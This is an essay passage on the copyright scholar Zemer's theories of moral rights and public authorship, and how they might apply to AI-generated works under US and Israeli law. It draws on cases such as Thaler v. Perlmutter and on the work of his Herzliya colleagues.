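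Zemer's argument for moral rights is strongest where somebody has put a false name on a work. *Copyright Nazi Plunder*, by Zemer and Lior in the *University of Western Australia Law Review*, describes how German publishers reissued books by Jewish authors under other names. Alice Urbach's Viennese cookbook was a bestseller in the 1930s. In 1938 Urbach had to give up the rights, and the publisher reissued the book under the name Rudolf Rösch, still with photographs of Urbach's hands preparing the dishes. After the war, she refused an offer to appear as Rösch's co-author. The publisher returned the rights only in 2020, decades after her death, after her granddaughter campaigned publicly. Zemer and Lior call for a worldwide effort to return stolen intellectual property as well as stolen objects. In such cases, restoring the author's name serves the author, the heirs and the public, and takes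 nothing away from readers.

### Intellectual property in constitutions

Around 2021, Zemer was also writing about the intellectual property clauses in national constitutions, though it is unclear where those articles were published. The American clause affects his plans for Holocaust art because it allows Congress to grant authors exclusive rights only "for limited Times". In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court let Congress extend existing copyrights by twenty years, and held that it may keep extending them as long as each term has an end. Zemer and Lior argue that telling the public who made a work, and what it originally meant, serves the clause's educational purpose. That argument may help justify moral rights in the United States, but it does not remove the time limit on copyright.

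## How far has Zemer's work turned to AI and robots?

Zemer's work has turned to AI and robots only a little. Reichman University's list of Zemer's publications has nearly fifty articles and chapters. One, a Hebrew chapter called "Artificial Intelligence and Copyright", is about AI, and none is about robots. The list stops in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it does not rule out later work. Zemer's known public remarks on AI since then are short and general. Colleagues in Herzliya have said much more on the subject, and it is easy to mistake their views for Zemer's.

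### Colleagues who wrote about robots and AI

The law school became interested in robots before Zemer was dean, mostly because of Dov Greenbaum, a patent lawyer and molecular biologist. Greenbaum directs the school's Zvi Meitar Institute, which has studied the legal implications of new technologies since October 2014. In a lecture in early 2016, reported in Hayadan's *Robots will replace every serviceman*, he asked who is responsible when a robot that runs on AI causes damage, and whether AI is a tool or a new type of creature with moral obligations.

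Zemer's "Multivoiced Authors", an article on the many voices within an author, appeared in the second issue of the *Cardozo Arts & Entertainment Law Journal* for 2017. The third issue included Amir Khoury's *Intellectual Property Rights for "Hubots"*, on who owns what a robot makes. Khoury (2017) argued that whatever a human-like robot produces independently is equivalent to a thing found in nature and should stay in the public domain for ever.

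Aviv Gaon, who had written with Zemer about the Marrakesh Treaty in 2015, was arguing for something close to the opposite at the time. Gaon's *Selected Publications & Conferences* lists a talk in Tel Aviv in November 2016 titled "Artificially Intelligent Copyright: Rethinking the Copyright Boundaries". By a March 2017 conference in California, the subtitle had changed to "Advocating for AI Authorship". Gaon has recalled that many people at first found these ideas irrelevant or even preposterous.

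They led to Gaon's doctoral dissertation at York University in 2019. Giuseppina D'Agostino supervised it, and Zemer sat on the supervisory committee with David Vaver, another senior copyright scholar. Gaon thanks both for their help with theory and legal doctrine, so Zemer probably influenced how the dissertation treats authorship. He may not have agreed with it, since a committee member can advise a student and judge an argument good enough for a doctorate while thinking its conclusion wrong. Gaon published a book on the subject, *The Future of Copyright in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2021.

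Gaon now lectures at the Radzyner school. According to Reichman University's *AI Summit* (2024), a report on an event that the Meitar Institute held with a law office, Gaon called for a comprehensive Israeli framework for regulating AI that would draw on American and European models but suit Israel's needs. The report does not mention Zemer.

### The chapter with Gaon

Zemer's one listed work on AI is a chapter he wrote with Gaon for a collection they edited with Greenbaum. The collection appears on Zemer's list as *Emerging Technologies: Legal Implications*, forthcoming in 2021. The legal publisher Nevo published it in 2022 with a new Hebrew subtitle meaning "Challenges in Israeli Law". Bar-Ilan University's catalogue adds a fourth editor, Sagi Lapid.

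Zemer wrote the chapter with Gaon, so neither its subject nor Gaon's earlier advocacy shows what Zemer thinks about AI authorship. The collection is better evidence of the breadth of his interest. It covers AI among several subjects, including digital monopolies in a chapter by Daphne Raban and Iris Soroker. Zemer also wrote the introduction with Gaon and Greenbaum.

Another chapter, Miriam Marcowitz-Bitton and Yifat Nahmias's *The Approach of Israeli Courts to Disruptive Technologies in Copyright* (2022), bears directly on how Israeli law might deal with AI. It examines four leading rulings on satellite broadcasts, streaming, cards that decode encrypted channels, and pirated copies online. In three of the four, the courts actively developed the law to fit the new technology, sometimes departing from the legislative history. Marcowitz-Bitton and Nahmias recommend more caution, because such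 rulings create uncertainty for businesses and let litigants advance their interests without a public debate. They thank Zemer and the other editors for comments.

An Israeli judge deciding whether a computer-generated picture has an author would face the same choice. The judge could interpret the word "author" in the statute broadly, as courts have done with other terms. But a ruling that AI output has an owner would affect far more people than a ruling about decoder cards, so the argument for leaving the question to parliament is stronger.

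### Zemer as dean

Since becoming dean, Zemer has supported teaching about new technology but has said little about AI in particular. He founded a master's programme in law and technology that is open to graduates in law and other subjects, and Reichman University's description of it mentions science and technology in general. The university's Hebrew biography of Zemer lists "law and technology" among his fields of research and teaching, but his English biography does not.

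In the Zvi Meitar Institute's *Emerging Technologies Program 2024-2025* (2024), a brochure for an undergraduate programme, Zemer praises the institute for giving students practical tools for "disruptive technologies" and preparing them for an "unprecedented reality". The brochure describes five student projects from the previous year: geoengineering, anti-satellite weapons, personalised medicine, anti-ageing treatments and the use of AI to gather intelligence from public sources. The AI project examined how software can find patterns in social media and public records, and recommended protections such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to data to protect individuals' identities. Zemer inherited both the programme, which Greenbaum created and teaches, and the institute, for whose establishment the brochure gives much of the credit to Sharon Rabin-Margalioth, a former dean.

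Zemer made his most direct public comment on AI in December 2024, when he opened a conference on AI and the law that the institute had organised with the Tel Aviv district of the Israel Bar Association. Reichman University (2025) reported that he stressed "the importance of combining human interaction with technology". That remark is general enough to be compatible with either view on whether AI can be an author. Other speakers were more specific. Meir Levin, a deputy attorney general, wanted regulation that balances innovation with the security of the public and of individuals, and a lawyer for Meta complained about inconsistent European rules. Two years earlier, Zemer gave a keynote at a conference on AI in Toronto in which Reichman University took part, but he spoke on another subject.

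### The human authorship requirement

Current law would be an obstacle to Zemer's theory because it generally accepts only human authors. In February 2023 the US Copyright Office applied this rule to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures that Kristina Kashtanova had generated using the program Midjourney. The office accepted copyright in the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not in the individual pictures. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the only author of an image, so the court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute.

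A user who writes a prompt, the text that tells a program what to produce, may have a detailed picture in mind and still leave most of the visible choices to the program. Eyal Brook, who heads the AI practice at the Israeli law firm S. Horowitz, describes the human author as the foundation on which copyright law was built in a 2026 article in The US-Israel Legal Review. Brook notes that many people regard a prompt as a suggestion rather than an instruction, which weakens the user's claim to be the author.

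Israeli practice is similar. In *Copyright in the Products of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two lawyers at the Israeli firm Meitar advise start-ups that the law does not protect a work made entirely by AI, but that a person who makes a substantial creative contribution by editing, selecting, combining or adapting the output may own rights in the result. Brook (2025) argues in a Hebrew article, *Copyright, Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Nature of the Creative Process*, that the fading role of the human creator undermines the basic principles of Israel's Copyright Act, and that works made with AI need new rules and presumptions.

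Cooper (2025) objects to the distinction in *The AI Authorship Distraction*, arguing that courts in the United States and Europe are creating two classes of rights for works that may be otherwise identical. If one illustrator drew a picture by hand and another generated an indistinguishable one with AI, only the first could stop people from copying their work. The objection has some force, although copyright has always depended partly on how a work came about. If two people independently photograph the same view, each owns the copyright in their own picture, but someone who copies one of those pictures gains no new copyright.

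Israel has gone further in settling whether companies may train AI on protected works. In December 2022, the Ministry of Justice published an opinion that, according to The Legal 500's *Israel Artificial Intelligence* (2024), permits such training in most circumstances. It relies mainly on fair use, and for some projects on a separate rule about incidental use. Zemer had welcomed Israel's move to an open-ended fair use test, and AI training would have been hard to fit into the old closed list. The opinion does not settle who owns what a model produces.

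### What Zemer's theory implies for AI output

Zemer developed his theory of public authorship for works by human authors, so applying it to AI output is an inference, not a view he is known to hold. The theory divides credit for every work between an individual and the public. Someone who types "a fishing village at dawn, in watercolour" and gets a finished picture has contributed seven words, while the program learned how to paint a village from a vast number of pictures that other people made. If labour deserves a reward, as Zemer argues, the public's share ought to be much larger here than in a novel that took someone five years to write.

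Zemer's theory requires the public to own its culture in common, so it does not quite place the picture in the public domain. He would therefore have to reject Khoury's comparison between a robot's output and a thing found in nature, since people made the culture that the robot draws on. Common ownership and the public domain would both stop the user from claiming the whole picture. Under common ownership, however, the public could in principle demand a payment from a company that sells such pictures, or set conditions, while in the public domain the company would owe nothing.

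The theory is less helpful in deciding which people deserve to be paid. Zemer's public includes everyone, from painters to shoemakers. An illustrator whose watercolours a company copied to train its model has a much more specific complaint than a shoemaker who only lived in the same society, but a fund for the whole public would treat them alike. Paying the illustrator directly would be fairer, but the illustrator's claim would be an ordinary one by an individual author, which does not need a theory of public authorship. Direct payment also conflicts with the broad fair use that Zemer supports, which might let the company train on the watercolours without paying.

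Locke's theory of property creates a different problem, because it could favour the owner of the machine. In "Of Property", Locke writes that the grass his horse has bitten and the turf his servant has cut become his property. An AI company could argue that its software is like the horse, so the company owns whatever the software produces. A user who pays for the software could make the same argument.

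Zemer's best reply would be Locke's "enough and as good" condition. A company can generate millions of pictures in a day, far more than a painter can finish in a lifetime. If the company held copyright in all of them, later artists would have trouble proving that they had not copied one. Copyright allows two people to create the same picture independently, but a lawsuit is expensive even for an artist who wins. This is a strong reason to deny copyright in purely automatic output, and it doesn't depend on accepting that the public is an author.

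Zemer's claim that our idea of an author could have been different leaves room for an idea that includes machines. But he also accepts that nobody can be an author without intending to be one, and whether a program can have such an intention is a question for philosophers of mind. It is harder for him to rule this out because he is willing to attribute an intention to the public, whose members are strangers who have never agreed to write anything.

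Brook's objections to machine authors also apply to the public, which is another problem for Zemer. The US-Israel Legal Review article points out that AI has no legal personhood, cannot enforce rights and needs no financial incentive to create. The public is not a legal person either and cannot sue unless somebody acts for it, and people would go on speaking their language and telling stories without royalties. Zemer can answer that the public, unlike a machine, consists of human beings who deserve a reward for their labour. That answer rests on fairness, so it will not persuade people who think copyright exists only to encourage new works.

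His account of moral rights as a duty to the public applies more easily. In April 2023 a song called "Heart on My Sleeve", which appeared to be by Drake and The Weeknd, spread across streaming services. Lim (2025) recounts in *Copyright Law in the Age of AI* that an anonymous producer had used AI to imitate their voices, and that listeners played the track millions of times before they found out. If audiences have an interest in knowing who made a work, as Zemer argues, the false impression wronged the listeners as well as the two singers. A rule requiring an honest credit would have served both and still allowed the song.

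It is less clear that the credit should also mention AI. Cooper argues that people learn almost nothing from such a disclosure, because artists use these tools in so many ways. One musician might use AI to remove background noise and another to generate a whole melody, and the same label would cover both. Zemer's argument would support a more informative credit that identifies who wrote the song and whose voice listeners are hearing.
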